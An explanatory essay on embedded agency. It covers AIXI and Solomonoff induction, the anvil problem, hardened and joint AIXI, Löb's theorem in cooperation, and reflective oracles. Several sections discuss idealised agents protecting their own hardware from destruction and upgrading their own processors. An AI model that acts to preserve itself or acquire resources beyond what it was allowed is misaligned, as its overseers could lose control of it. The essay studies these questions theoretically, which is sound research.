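# Self-improvement by agents that are part of their world: changing their own hardware and making provable agreements

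## What do standard models assume about where an agent stands?

In the theory of artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions to pursue a goal. Most mathematical models treat the agent as separate from the world, connected to it only by the observations it receives and the actions it takes. A real agent runs on a machine that is part of the world, draws power from it and can break. The agent may be able to fit that machine with a faster processor, and it may meet other agents that can work out what it is about to do. Researchers in embedded agency study how the theory of learning and choice has to change when the agent is a physical part of its world. Two of their problems concern self-improvement. One is what an agent can gain from changing its own hardware and whether it can trust the result. The other is how agents that can inspect one another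 might reach agreements that each can verify.

The older models deserve a careful look first, because they achieve a lot, and because most of what they achieve depends on the line.

### Predicting with weighted hypotheses

A predictor is a procedure that assigns probabilities to the next observation, given the observations so far. Predictors are usually scored by logarithmic loss, which is −log₂ p bits if the predictor gave probability p to what then happened. The loss is zero when p is 1, one bit when p is 1/2, and three bits when p is 1/8. The probability that a predictor gives to a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities it gives to the successive observations, so the losses add up to −log₂ of the whole sequence's probability.

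A Bayesian predictor starts from a hypothesis class, a set of possible worlds, each of which assigns its own probability to every sequence of observations. The predictor gives each hypothesis ν a positive prior weight w(ν), with the weights summing to at most 1, and predicts with the weighted sum

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\nu(x).$$

After each observation, Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the observation, then rescales the weights. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's essay *Embedded World-Models* compares this to allocating trust among experts, where an expert who predicts a little better than the group gets a little more say.

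If the true hypothesis μ is in the class, then ξ(x) is at least w(μ)·μ(x) for every sequence x, because no term in the sum is negative. Mathematicians say that ξ *dominates* μ. Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total loss exceeds that of μ by at most log₂(1/w(μ)) bits, however long the sequence is.

If the true hypothesis has prior weight 1/8, the total excess never exceeds log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Suppose the true hypothesis is "every bit is a 1", and the other 7/8 of the weight is on "the bits are fair coin flips". The mixture gives the first 1 a probability of 1/8 + 7/16 = 9/16, which adds 0.83 bits to the excess. After three 1s, the total is about 2.09 bits and the true hypothesis holds just over half of the weight. After ten, the total is 2.99 bits and the true hypothesis holds more than 99 per cent of the weight, so later predictions add almost nothing.

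If a predictor's total extra loss is bounded, it cannot keep being wrong by the same amount forever. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) derives the simplest version of this result, that the expected excess loss per observation tends to zero. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gives a form of a stronger theorem, due to David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, in which the probabilities that the mixture assigns to the whole future converge, with probability 1, to the true ones. The world need not be stationary, as long as some hypothesis in the class describes how it changes. The theorem does require the class to contain the truth with positive weight, a condition called *grain of truth*.

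So which hypotheses should go into the class? Ray Solomonoff's answer, from the 1960s, was every one that a computer program can express. Imagine a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and feed it coin flips in place of a program. The Solomonoff mixture gives a sequence x the probability that the machine's output begins with x. A particular program of ℓ bits turns up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so short programs count for much more than long ones. Written as a weighted sum, the mixture gives each hypothesis ν a weight of about 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. (Some programs run forever without printing anything further, so the probabilities can sum to slightly less than 1. The theory allows for this.)

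The earlier bound means that if a true hypothesis takes 1,000 bits to write down, the mixture's extra loss over an unlimited future is at most about 1,000 bits. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that a specialised machine can still beat the mixture on its own favourite sequence, as a machine that predicts only zeroes does on a string of zeroes, but never by more than the machine's complexity. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives the digits of π as an example. After the first few digits, the mixture assigns a high probability to the correct next digit. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) states the convergence result for every computable probability distribution. However, no program can calculate the mixture exactly. A program can only approximate it from below, with estimates that rise over time but give no indication of how close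 they are to the true value.

### AIXI

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which he first described in 2000, adds actions and rewards to Solomonoff's mixture, which only makes predictions. In each cycle the agent outputs an action, the world responds with an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent reads both before it acts again. Hutter pictures this as two Turing machines joined by two tapes, one carrying actions out and the other carrying observations and rewards back. Each machine also has its own work tape for calculations, and the two work tapes are "mutually inaccessible".

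AIXI chooses its action in cycle k by the rule

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over every program q that, when given the actions a₁ to a_m, outputs exactly these observations o and rewards r on the universal machine U. Each such program contributes 2^(−ℓ(q)), and together they give the Solomonoff-style weight of that course of events. The square bracket is the total reward from now until the final cycle m. The alternating sums and maxima work backwards from the end, averaging over what the world might do, then assuming the best action, and repeating this until only the present action is left to choose. Learning needs no separate step, because programs that contradict the history so far drop out of the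 sum.

Hutter argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. He claimed that it is universally optimal, but proved only that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in one. The predictor's good performance does not carry over to rewards, as one of his examples shows. Suppose the first action leads to either reward 1 forever or reward 0 forever, and there are two possible worlds, which differ only in which action is the good one. Whatever an agent does first, in one of these worlds it will receive reward 0 forever, even if it learns the truth one cycle later. Learning theorems guarantee accurate predictions along the path the agent takes, but not that the path is a good one.

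No computer can run AIXI. Hutter also defined a version with limits on program length l and computing time t, but it needs time on the order of t·2^l per cycle, far too much for anything except toy problems. The problem that matters here is separate from these practical limits and concerns where AIXI stands relative to its world.

### Three assumptions in the picture

The two-machine diagram contains three assumptions about the relation between agent and world, and it helps to keep them apart.

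Nothing the environment machine does reaches the agent's work tape, so the world cannot alter the agent's computation. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe AIXI as a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes' separation of mind from matter, whose policy is "not overwritten by anything that happens in the environment". AIXI's actions adapt to what it observes, but the rule that turns a history into an action never changes. Its memory is equally safe, whereas a real agent's memory is part of the environment, which can modify it, as Orseau and Ring point out in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) lists perfect memory among AIXI's unrealistic assumptions, along with enormous computing resources and the inability to modify itself. Hutter also saw the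 difficulty, and discussed a robot that works perfectly until its battery runs flat and then stops for good, before it has had time to learn that batteries need charging.

The second assumption is that the world contains nothing as powerful as the agent. AIXI's hypothesis class contains only environments whose probabilities a program can at least approximate from below, and no program can approximate AIXI itself this way. As Meulemans and colleagues explain, an environment that contains another AIXI is therefore outside the class. AIXI's prior then lacks a grain of truth, meaning that it gives the true environment no probability, so the convergence theorem does not apply.

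Finally, standard models assume that the agent affects the world only through the actions it chooses. In the diagram, the action tape is the agent's only output. A physical computer has many others. It gives off heat, it takes a measurable time to answer, and another program may be able to read its memory. If a rival can read an agent's source code, the way the agent makes decisions influences the rival before the agent acts.

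Any of the three assumptions can fail while the others hold. Two chess machines of equal strength, sealed in steel and joined by a cable, violate only the second. A robot with a failing battery, alone on an island, violates the first. A tamper-proof program violates the third if much simpler programs can read its code. Real agents usually violate all three, which is partly why the literature tends to treat them as one.

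### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) is the standard introduction to agents without these protections. Demski and Garrabrant contrast two characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. His mind is not part of the game, so he never has to think about it and can treat himself as an unchanging atom. AIXI is the same kind of agent. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic"; a plainer name is *outside agent*.

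Emmy lives inside her environment and is an *embedded agent*. Alexei can treat the game as a function from button presses to pictures and look for the input with the best output. Emmy has no such function. Her action is part of the world that contains her, and since she will take only one, it is unclear what it means to compare it with the others. She is also smaller than her world, so she cannot store an exact model of it, let alone of every world that might be the real one. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her, so she can reason about herself and improve herself, but things can also go wrong inside her.

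Demski and Garrabrant use these differences to divide the subject into four problems. *Decision theory*, in their sense, is about how to choose when outcomes are not a clear function of actions, including when the world contains copies of the agent or good predictions of it. *Embedded world-models* is about forming beliefs that fit inside an agent much smaller than the world, when the true world is not in its hypothesis class. *Robust delegation* is about an agent that builds a more intelligent successor and wants it to keep the same goals. The agent decides what to build, but the successor will be far more intelligent, so either could be said to hold all the power. *Subsystem alignment* is about keeping an agent's parts from working against it, as when a subroutine for making money pursues money at the expense of what the money was for. Demski and Garrabrant warn that the four problems overlap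 heavily. For instance, an environment much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, which makes it unclear where the agent's outputs end.

Researchers disagree about how far to remove the line between agent and environment. Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) removes it completely by having the environment perform all of the agent's computations. Orseau's reason, given in MIRI's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), was that any intelligent program people run on a computer will be part of the world and computed by it. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this framework captures the problems of embeddedness, but doubt that one with so few assumptions makes a useful theory of intelligence. Orseau and Ring define an agent's intelligence from the standpoint of a designer who selects the agent and places it in the environment, and MIRI worries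 that this designer still thinks about reality from outside.

### Changing oneself and meeting equals

In this literature, self-improvement is a change that an agent makes to itself, or to a successor it builds, to reach its goals better. The change may be to software, as with Gödel machines, which are programs that rewrite their own code after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. It may also be to hardware, meaning the speed, memory or reliability of the machine that runs the agent.

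AIXI cannot do either. Nothing it writes on its action tape can change its work tape, and with unlimited computing power it would have no use for a faster processor. For an embedded agent, fitting a memory module is an action in the world like moving a chair, but it changes the part of the world that does the agent's thinking. This breaks the first assumption, because events in the world have altered the computation that picks the agent's actions. A model with a fixed policy on a protected tape cannot describe that change.

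The second assumption fails when an agent deals with others as capable as itself. To predict an equal, an agent has to predict something whose behaviour depends on predictions of the agent itself, and a hypothesis class of weaker things doesn't contain anything like that. If the agents can also read one another's code, the third assumption fails too.

### Proofs and their limits

An agent about to replace its own processor or rely on an unfamiliar agent's promise cannot test every situation that might come up. It could instead try to prove from the relevant code that things will go well, but two theorems of mathematical logic limit what it can prove.

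A formal theory consists of a precise language, a list of axioms, and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A proof in the theory is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by one of the rules. A simple program can check a proof. Peano arithmetic, the usual theory of the whole numbers, is a standard example of a formal theory. Since statements and proofs are strings of symbols, and numbers can encode strings, a theory of numbers can express statements about its own proofs. Logicians write □P for "there is a proof of P in this theory". A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

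Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) shows that no consistent theory with mechanically checkable axioms and enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. For example, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove the sentence "there is no proof of 0 = 1 in Peano arithmetic". Stronger theories can prove that sentence, but none of them can prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

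Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, is more general. If a theory of this kind proves "if P is provable in this theory, then P", it already proves P. Demski and Garrabrant write it as

$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P.$$

Goldbach's conjecture, for example, says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If Peano arithmetic could prove "if Goldbach's conjecture is provable in Peano arithmetic, then it is true", it could also prove the conjecture itself. This seems odd at first, because someone who trusts Peano arithmetic will accept "if it is provable, then it is true" for any statement. But Peano arithmetic can prove that sentence only for statements it can prove anyway.

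Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem. A theory that proves its own consistency proves that 0 = 1 has no proof. It therefore proves "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", because a conditional with a false "if" clause is true. By Löb's theorem, the theory then proves 0 = 1, so it is inconsistent. For an embedded agent, Löb's theorem is an obstacle to trusting a successor that reasons in the same theory, but it also helps two agents prove that they will cooperate.

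### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is a standard test case for cooperation between agents. Two players each choose, once and at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell below is the row player's payoff.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 3 points and cooperating earns 2. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting is better by one point either way, so two players who reason like this both defect and get 1 each, although both would get 2 by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. The game has only one round, so neither player can later punish defection or reward cooperation.

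The argument assumes that the other player's choice is independent of one's own, much as Alexei's thoughts are independent of the game. Suppose instead that the players are identical copies of one program in identical situations. They will make the same choice, so they can only get 2 points each or 1 point each. Meulemans and colleagues show that an agent will cooperate if it counts its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice. Causal decision theorists, who evaluate actions only by their effects, reply that one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's, and that defecting still earns one more point than cooperating whatever the copy does. Demski and Garrabrant trace the disagreement to where the boundary around "yourself" is drawn, since Emmy controls both copies under some definitions and only one under others.

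## What goes wrong when a predictor is part of the world it predicts?

The convergence theorem for Bayesian mixtures applies to a predictor that observes the world from outside. When the predictor is a physical part of that world, its forecasts can influence the events it forecasts, which leads to problems of self-reference. Events can also damage or alter the machine making the predictions. If an agent treats its own past actions as data, trying to explain them can spoil its predictions of everything else. These problems have different causes, and fixing one can leave the others unsolved, although critics of AIXI often attribute them all to its "dualism".

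### Self-reference

Suppose a device reads the probability p that a predictor gives to the next bit being 1, then outputs 1 if p is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Whenever the predictor is certain of one bit, the device outputs the other. Keeping p at 1/2 doesn't help, because the device then outputs only 0s. That is one of the easiest patterns to predict, but as soon as the predictor lowers p to follow it, the device switches to 1s.

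The predictor always gives the bit that appears a probability of at most 1/2, so it loses at least one bit per observation. Suppose the predictor is a Bayesian mixture, and the combined world of predictor and device is one of its hypotheses, with prior weight 1/1024. That hypothesis predicts every bit with certainty, so the mixture's total loss cannot exceed log₂ 1024 = 10 bits. But the device forces a loss of at least 11 bits by the eleventh observation. The same contradiction eventually arises for any positive weight, so the true world cannot be in the hypothesis class.

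If the predictor is a program, a slightly longer program can run it, reverse each forecast, and so predict the device perfectly. Every computable predictor therefore fails on some sequence that another program predicts perfectly. Solomonoff's mixture learns all such sequences, but only because no program can compute the mixture. A device that reverses the mixture's forecasts is then not a program either, and it falls outside the class of worlds that the mixture can learn.

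Such a device can be as ordinary as a player in the game of matching pennies. Two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A player who can anticipate the other's choice acts as the device.

AIXI is outside its own hypothesis class for a related reason. Suppose a program tried to approximate the probability of each of AIXI's actions from below, as the class requires, so that its estimates could rise but never fall. AIXI chooses by comparing expected rewards, and the program cannot determine when its estimates of those rewards have settled. One action might lead by 0.61 to 0.60 after a million steps of calculation and trail after a billion. Once the program has given the leading action a probability above 1/2, it cannot lower that probability if the lead changes. Wyeth and Hutter describe this using levels of incomputability, with AIXI's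 actions at a harder level than anything in its class. If the class grew to include worlds that contain AIXI, an agent built on the larger class would ordinarily be even harder to compute, and would still be outside that class. Reflective oracles can avoid this regress by randomising in the awkward cases.

Real machines have a more practical version of the problem. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes a predictor that considers only programs shorter than l bits that run for at most t steps between observations. The predictor has to run these programs, so it takes more than t steps itself, and so does the world that contains it. It therefore gives zero probability to its own existence. With l = 20 there are about a million programs, and with t = 1,000 the predictor may need a billion steps per observation, a million times the limit it places on the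 world. Raising t doesn't help because the predictor's running time rises with it.

Programmers have long known how to write short programs that print their own source code, so self-description alone isn't the obstacle. A complete model, however, must track the state of the whole world. A memory of n bits has 2ⁿ possible states, while a world with N bits, some of which make up that memory, has up to 2ᴺ. If N is larger than n, the memory cannot hold a different record for every state of the world. Some worlds are regular enough to compress, but a model that works out the future in full detail must still work out what the agent will do after consulting it. An agent that does the opposite of what the model forecasts it will do recreates the device.

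An agent inside the world must therefore use models that, as Demski and Garrabrant put it, fit inside the thing they describe. Such models leave things out, and the agent needs some way to be uncertain about calculations it has no time to finish. When Soares wrote, he saw no satisfactory theory of this uncertainty. He also pointed out that "all computable worlds" is an odd hypothesis class for an embedded agent, since almost none of those worlds contain the agent, and nobody had defined exactly what it means for a world to contain a given algorithm. Scoring predictions becomes awkward too, because a predictor can improve its forecasts about a coin by smashing the coin-tossing machine, and it isn't obvious whether that should count as learning.

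### Damage to the machine

The anvil problem is the usual example of physical interference. Suppose engineers somehow built AIXI and put it in charge of a robot. The robot finds an anvil and drops it on the computer running AIXI to see what happens. The question is whether anything in AIXI's formula would have given it a reason not to.

AIXI has hypotheses in which, after the anvil falls, the camera shows only black, every reward is zero and no action makes any difference, but it has none in which its own computation ends. The formula assumes that AIXI will still be choosing the best action in every later cycle. In *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue about the model's limits, Bensinger (2014) objects that AIXI's future behaviour depends on a changeable physical object that stores its memories, and that no hypothesis in the class expresses this. Bensinger adds that a sensor pointed at the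 memory cells would not help, because AIXI could predict every reading correctly and still rule out any effect of damaged cells on what it remembers.

But AIXI may not need to represent its own death to avoid it. The hypothesis of black screens and zero rewards would be enough if it had a high enough weight. Experience is a poor guide to the danger, because an agent gathers data only while its hardware works. If one hypothesis gives every cycle a 1 per cent chance of destruction and another says there is no danger, each cycle the agent survives multiplies the relative weight of the dangerous hypothesis by 0.99. After 500 cycles, that weight is below 1 per cent of its starting value. This happens whenever the agent survives that long, however dangerous the world really is.

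Careful teachers could help by giving AIXI low rewards whenever the robot gets near fire or heavy objects, so that it learns to keep away before anything fatal happens. *The Problem with AIXI* points out that punishment comes too late once the anvil has fallen. A commenter replied that this is true of any learner that starts out ignorant, and that the commenter's own children would have been maimed or killed long ago without supervision. Bensinger largely accepted this. He wrote that his criticism would be very wrong if AIXI began without a concept of death but eventually arrived at one, and that the key question was whether AIXI ever "grows up" into a consistently rational agent.

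Soares looked for a case in which the outside model fails even when the agent knows everything about the world, and proposed the Heating Up game. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize for a reward of 1, or crack the box open and take all ten for a reward of 10. Cracking the box requires a very long calculation. The box also contains a thermometer, and if the agent gives off too much heat, the box destroys all the prizes and the agent gets 0.

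If q is the chance that the calculation will overheat the agent, cracking the box is worth 10(1 − q) on average, which is better than taking one prize whenever q is below 0.9. The agent's best choice therefore depends on q, which depends on its hardware and on how it does the calculation. Neither appears in the two-machine picture. Suppose two agents always give the same answers to the same inputs, but one looks up the key to the box in a table while the other works it out from scratch. They are the same agent in the outside model, but in the game the first gets 10 while the second overheats and gets 0. Soares concluded that no combination of an environment and an agent in the standard framework captures the game.

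Like its heat, the contents of a machine's memory can affect the world without passing through the action tape. Researchers at MIRI built a small simulated world in which another party will trade goods worth $100 for goods worth $1, but only after inspecting the customer's memory and finding a simple program committed to the deal in eight registers. Hutter's time-limited version of AIXI can write only to its output register, so it never gets the $100, however long it trains. If an engineer connected the output to the program registers, the machine might rewrite itself in the first cycle, after which the theorems about AIXI would no longer apply to it.

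Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, argues that the Heating Up game is not a very good example. If an approximation of AIXI controls which calculations run on its hardware, it will see what happens after the heavy ones and learn that they produce heat. If it has no such control, the game is unfair because it penalizes the agent for something it cannot change. Even then, the agent could learn to predict that it will heat up in similar situations. Wyeth adds that the details depend on where one draws the boundary of the AIXI approximation. This answers the claim that an AIXI-like machine could never learn about its own heat. It is a weaker answer to Soares's complaint that the formal framework has no place for heat, because the control over calculations that Wyeth describes would have to be one of the agent's actions, and in AIXI it isn't.

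Wyeth's own version of the game, in which overheating makes the hardware take actions that the agent did not intend, is harder for AIXI. AIXI would never learn to predict this effect because it plans its decisions rather than predicting them. Wyeth credits Samuel Alexander with a simpler case, in which a robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its processor and make it misbehave.

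Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot gets a reward of 1 for staying outside, 5 for cleaning a radioactive room, and −20 for smashing the equipment in the room. The robot always chooses to clean, but half of the time a flipped bit makes it smash the equipment instead. Entering the room is then worth ½ × 5 − ½ × 20 = −7.5 on average, so the robot should stay out. But AIXI's history records only that it entered, smashed the equipment, and received −20. AIXI correctly learns that smashing equipment is bad, but it still values entering and cleaning at 5, so it will choose that plan again after every accident.

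Wyeth and Hutter devised a variant to deal with this, which Wyeth calls "hardened AIXI", after the practice of hardening electronics against radiation. Hardened AIXI ignores the record of what its body did. At every step, it uses the observations and rewards received so far to recalculate which actions it would have chosen. In the robot's recalculated history, it entered the room, chose to clean, and lost 20 about half of the time. The agent now treats the fault as a property of the room, so it values entering at −7.5 and stays outside.

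The method is exact when the fault affects only actions. Let f be a rule, possibly random, that turns the chosen action into the one that takes place, given everything that has happened so far. Because hardened AIXI's choices depend only on what it has observed, placing f between its choice and the robot's arm is equivalent to having an ordinary AIXI play a game whose rules include f. Both produce the same observations with the same probabilities, and therefore the same expected reward. If AIXI's hypothesis class can express f, hardened AIXI can learn to work around the fault. For example, if faulty wiring always swaps left and right, it will learn to choose left in order to go right.

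Hardened AIXI learns about the fault by seeing its effects, so it still has to survive the accidents it learns from. It also relies on its record of past observations and its calculation of what it would have done both being undamaged. It can't correct for radiation that flips bits in either one. The repair therefore shrinks the part of the robot that must be protected, but doesn't eliminate it.

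### Could AIXI treat its own computer as a tool?

Much of this debate took place on the forum LessWrong, where defenders of AIXI gave what is probably the best answer to the anvil problem. They argued that AIXI could discover its own computer the way it discovers everything else, without needing the hypothesis that the computer is AIXI. Suppose it notices a large machine whose outputs always match its own actions. A fairly simple explanation is that its actions reach the world through that machine. AIXI could test this by making a small, harmless change to the machine instead of dropping an anvil on it. If the test supported the explanation, AIXI would have a reason to protect the machine, because without it AIXI's actions would no longer affect its rewards. AIXI might even find that certain improvements to the machine are followed by higher rewards, and make more of them.

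This works fairly well as a defence against gross damage. One commenter on Bensinger's dialogue described an AIXI running on several machines that are in different places and share all their data. If one is destroyed, the agent can no longer observe or act in that place. It can notice that its rewards fall, and predict that losing the remaining machines would have the same effect. Another commenter asked how the agent would conclude from a blank camera that its goals were in danger. The reply was that if losing machines did not lower its rewards, the agent would have no reason to mind losing them. The first commenter admitted that cutting the cables between the machines would be a harder case, because there would then be more than one agent.

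Another proposal was to put several copies of the time-limited AIXI in one room, with cameras, mirrors, and cables that let each copy read the others' observations and rewards. Eventually, the simplest program that accounts for all of this data might compute every copy in the same way. If an anvil then fell on one copy and the others read garbage from its cable, each survivor would have evidence about what an anvil would do to it. A sceptic objected that the destruction of one copy is just another observation to the others, since their own input continues, and that a full model of a copy is too large for the hypothesis class. The objection about size seems less serious, since a rough model of a computer is enough to predict what an anvil does to it. The first objection does mean that the survivors could only ever predict garbage, and never an end to their observations, but predicting garbage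 and low rewards would still keep them away from anvils.

The defence gets weaker as the agent's model of the machine becomes more detailed. AIXI's calculations treat an action as an input that appears on the output wires. Critics on the forum pointed out that the circuits behind those wires, which compute the action, therefore serve no purpose in the calculations. The circuits use power, give off heat and might catch fire, so an agent looking for savings would have a reason to remove them. Testing a small change first might not reveal the error. If the change makes the machine behave badly, AIXI's history contains a run of bad actions, as it did in the radioactive room, and AIXI plans to choose better ones from now on.

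The same difficulty arises with hardware improvements, and this case matters more for self-improvement. Suppose a robot finds the winning move in 6 positions out of 10 with its present processor, and would find it in 9 with a better one. AIXI's formula assumes that AIXI will make the best choice in every future cycle, whichever processor the robot has. Under that assumption, the upgrade adds a cost without improving the robot's play. AIXI would also find greater speed hard to interpret. It counts time in cycles of action and observation, so a faster processor would make the world appear to slow down.

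Hardened AIXI looks more promising. A gap between the actions it would have chosen and the results it observed would count as a fault in the world, so an upgrade that narrows the gap would be worth making. But a real machine would have to recalculate its past choices with the same limited processor that made them, so it would tend to find the same mediocre moves and see no gap. A machine with more computing time for the recalculation might see its old moves as errors and learn to look for more computing power, but nobody has proved that it would.

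Wyeth has come to doubt that the theory of AIXI can deal directly with limited computing power. An agent with AIXI's unlimited resources doesn't need a calculator or a notepad, so it has no reason to consider when to use one. The tool defence can therefore explain why an AIXI-like agent would look after the machine that carries out its actions, but not why the agent would use resources to improve its own thinking.

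### Learning from one's own actions

AIXI takes its actions as inputs and does Solomonoff-style induction only on its *percepts*, each of which is an observation together with a reward. An obvious way to make AIXI more like an embedded agent is to apply Solomonoff's mixture to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, because if the agent is part of the world, the laws that produce its percepts also produce its actions.

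Researchers usually assumed that this would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter could find no solid proof and set out to investigate. They call the agent *joint AIXI*. If h is the history so far, it predicts the next percept e after an action a with the ratio

$$\xi(e\mid h\,a)=\frac{\xi(h\,a\,e)}{\xi(h\,a)},$$

where ξ is now Solomonoff's mixture over whole histories. It then plans ahead in the same way as AIXI. The difference is in how the weights change. In AIXI, a hypothesis gains weight by predicting percepts well. In joint AIXI, it can also gain weight by predicting the agent's actions, so each action is evidence about which world the agent is in.

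Treating its own action as evidence can change what an agent does in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose an agent has two equally likely hypotheses about itself and a similar opponent. Under one, each player cooperates with probability 0.9, and under the other, with probability 0.1. If joint AIXI considers cooperating, the weight of the cooperative hypothesis rises to 0.9, and the chance that the opponent cooperates becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it considers defecting, that chance is 0.18. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating is worth 0.82 × 2 = 1.64 and defecting is worth 0.18 × 3 + 0.82 × 1 = 1.36, so joint AIXI cooperates. AIXI does not treat its own action as evidence, so it puts the opponent's chance of cooperating at 0.5 either way. It values cooperating at 1 and defecting at 2, so it defects. Wyeth considers it useful to treat one's own actions as evidence in games against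 copies of oneself.

The drawback is that joint AIXI may fail to learn very simple facts. Wyeth and Hutter consider a world where every action is 0 or 1 and the only percept is a reward equal to the action just taken, so the history is a series of matching pairs, such as 00 11 11 00. They show that, for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's probability that the percept will copy the action does not converge to 1. It keeps falling back below some fixed level, however long the history gets. If that level is 0.9, then by the hundredth time this happens, the mixture has given the percepts seen so far a total probability of less than 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, and the total continues to shrink towards zero. AIXI cannot fail in this way, because the copying rule is one of the hypotheses that its mixture dominates.

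The proof adapts a theorem from *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, an earlier paper that Hutter co-wrote. That paper examines whether Solomonoff's mixture can learn a pattern in certain bits of a sequence when an adversary chooses all the other bits. The motivation was supervised learning, where examples may be much harder to predict than their labels. Wyeth and Hutter replace the examples with actions and the labels with percepts.

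The mixture's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, so mathematicians usually correct them by *normalisation*, dividing each one by their sum. Wyeth and Hutter also show, more surprisingly, that the normalised mixture learns any deterministic environment, whatever actions the agent takes, as long as the percepts never stop. The copying world is deterministic, so the normalised mixture learns it even along the action sequences on which the original fails.

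Together, the theorems show that in the bad cases joint AIXI keeps giving the missing probability to the history breaking off altogether, not to the wrong reward. If the normalised forecast of the correct percept tends to 1, the wrong percept's share must tend to 0. For example, joint AIXI might give 0.6 to the correct percept, 0.001 to the wrong one, and 0.399 to no further output. Normalisation turns the 0.6 into 0.6/0.601, or about 0.998.

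The positive theorem covers only deterministic environments. Wyeth and Hutter think it is unlikely to extend to random ones, but the question is open. The theorem also doesn't show how fast the agent learns. AIXI has stronger guarantees for the histories that its own actions produce. Wyeth and Hutter also describe a different mixture, which converts each hypothesis about whole histories into one about percepts given actions before averaging them. This mixture's predictions are never worse than AIXI's or joint AIXI's by more than a constant factor. Within each hypothesis, an action can still be evidence about the world, but the agent no longer reweights hypotheses by how well they predicted its actions.

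The negative theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that joint AIXI would actually go wrong. The harmful action sequences come from an adversary, and no program can generate them. A working agent would follow joint AIXI's policy, which may never produce those sequences. Wyeth and Hutter study the worst case because joint AIXI's own choices lie outside its hypothesis class, which makes it hard to prove anything useful about them. Wyeth calls the situation messy and grants that MIRI's researchers had a point in objecting to AIXI's treatment of actions.

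Joint AIXI does not cope with the radioactive room either. It treats its past actions as evidence, but it plans like AIXI and assumes that it will control every future choice. Wyeth prefers an agent that chooses only its present action and predicts its later ones. Such an agent could learn that it tends to misbehave near radiation, and stay away. It could also distrust itself without good reason. In Wyeth's example "Sink or swim", an agent on an island wants to reach another island and is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could choose to sink and drown. If arriving is worth 10, drowning −100 and staying put 0, an agent that gives a probability of 0.2 to its own sinking values jumping in at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so it stays on the island and never gets the evidence that it would have swum.

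## Can a predictor include itself in what it predicts?

The reversing device defeats any predictor that must give a single definite forecast, because the device can always do the opposite. Game theorists solved the same problem in matching pennies by letting the players randomise. If each player shows heads with probability 1/2, neither can gain by predicting the other. In 2015, researchers at MIRI found a way to build this randomness into prediction, using an imaginary device called a reflective oracle.

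### An oracle that answers questions about its own users

In the theory of computation, an oracle is a hypothetical device that a program can consult for the answer to a certain kind of question, however hard the answer would be to work out. Theorists use oracles to find out what would follow if some obstacle to calculation disappeared. A halting oracle, for example, reports whether a given program will ever stop. A player in matching pennies could use it to predict any ordinary program, but not an opponent who also consults the oracle, so two players with halting oracles would be no better off.

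Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, defined an oracle whose answers also cover the programs that consult it. Each question names a program M, which may flip coins, and a number p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability above p. Writing 1 for yes and 0 for no, the oracle O is *reflective* if, for every program M that always finishes with a 0 or a 1,

$$P(M=1)>p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p)=1, \qquad P(M=1)<p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p)=0.$$

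When the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer yes or no, or choose between them at random with any bias.

The reversing device becomes a short program R. It queries the oracle on whether R itself outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If that probability were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer yes, and R would never output 1. If it were below 1/2, the oracle would always answer no, and R would always output 1. The probability must therefore be exactly 1/2, which means the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin.

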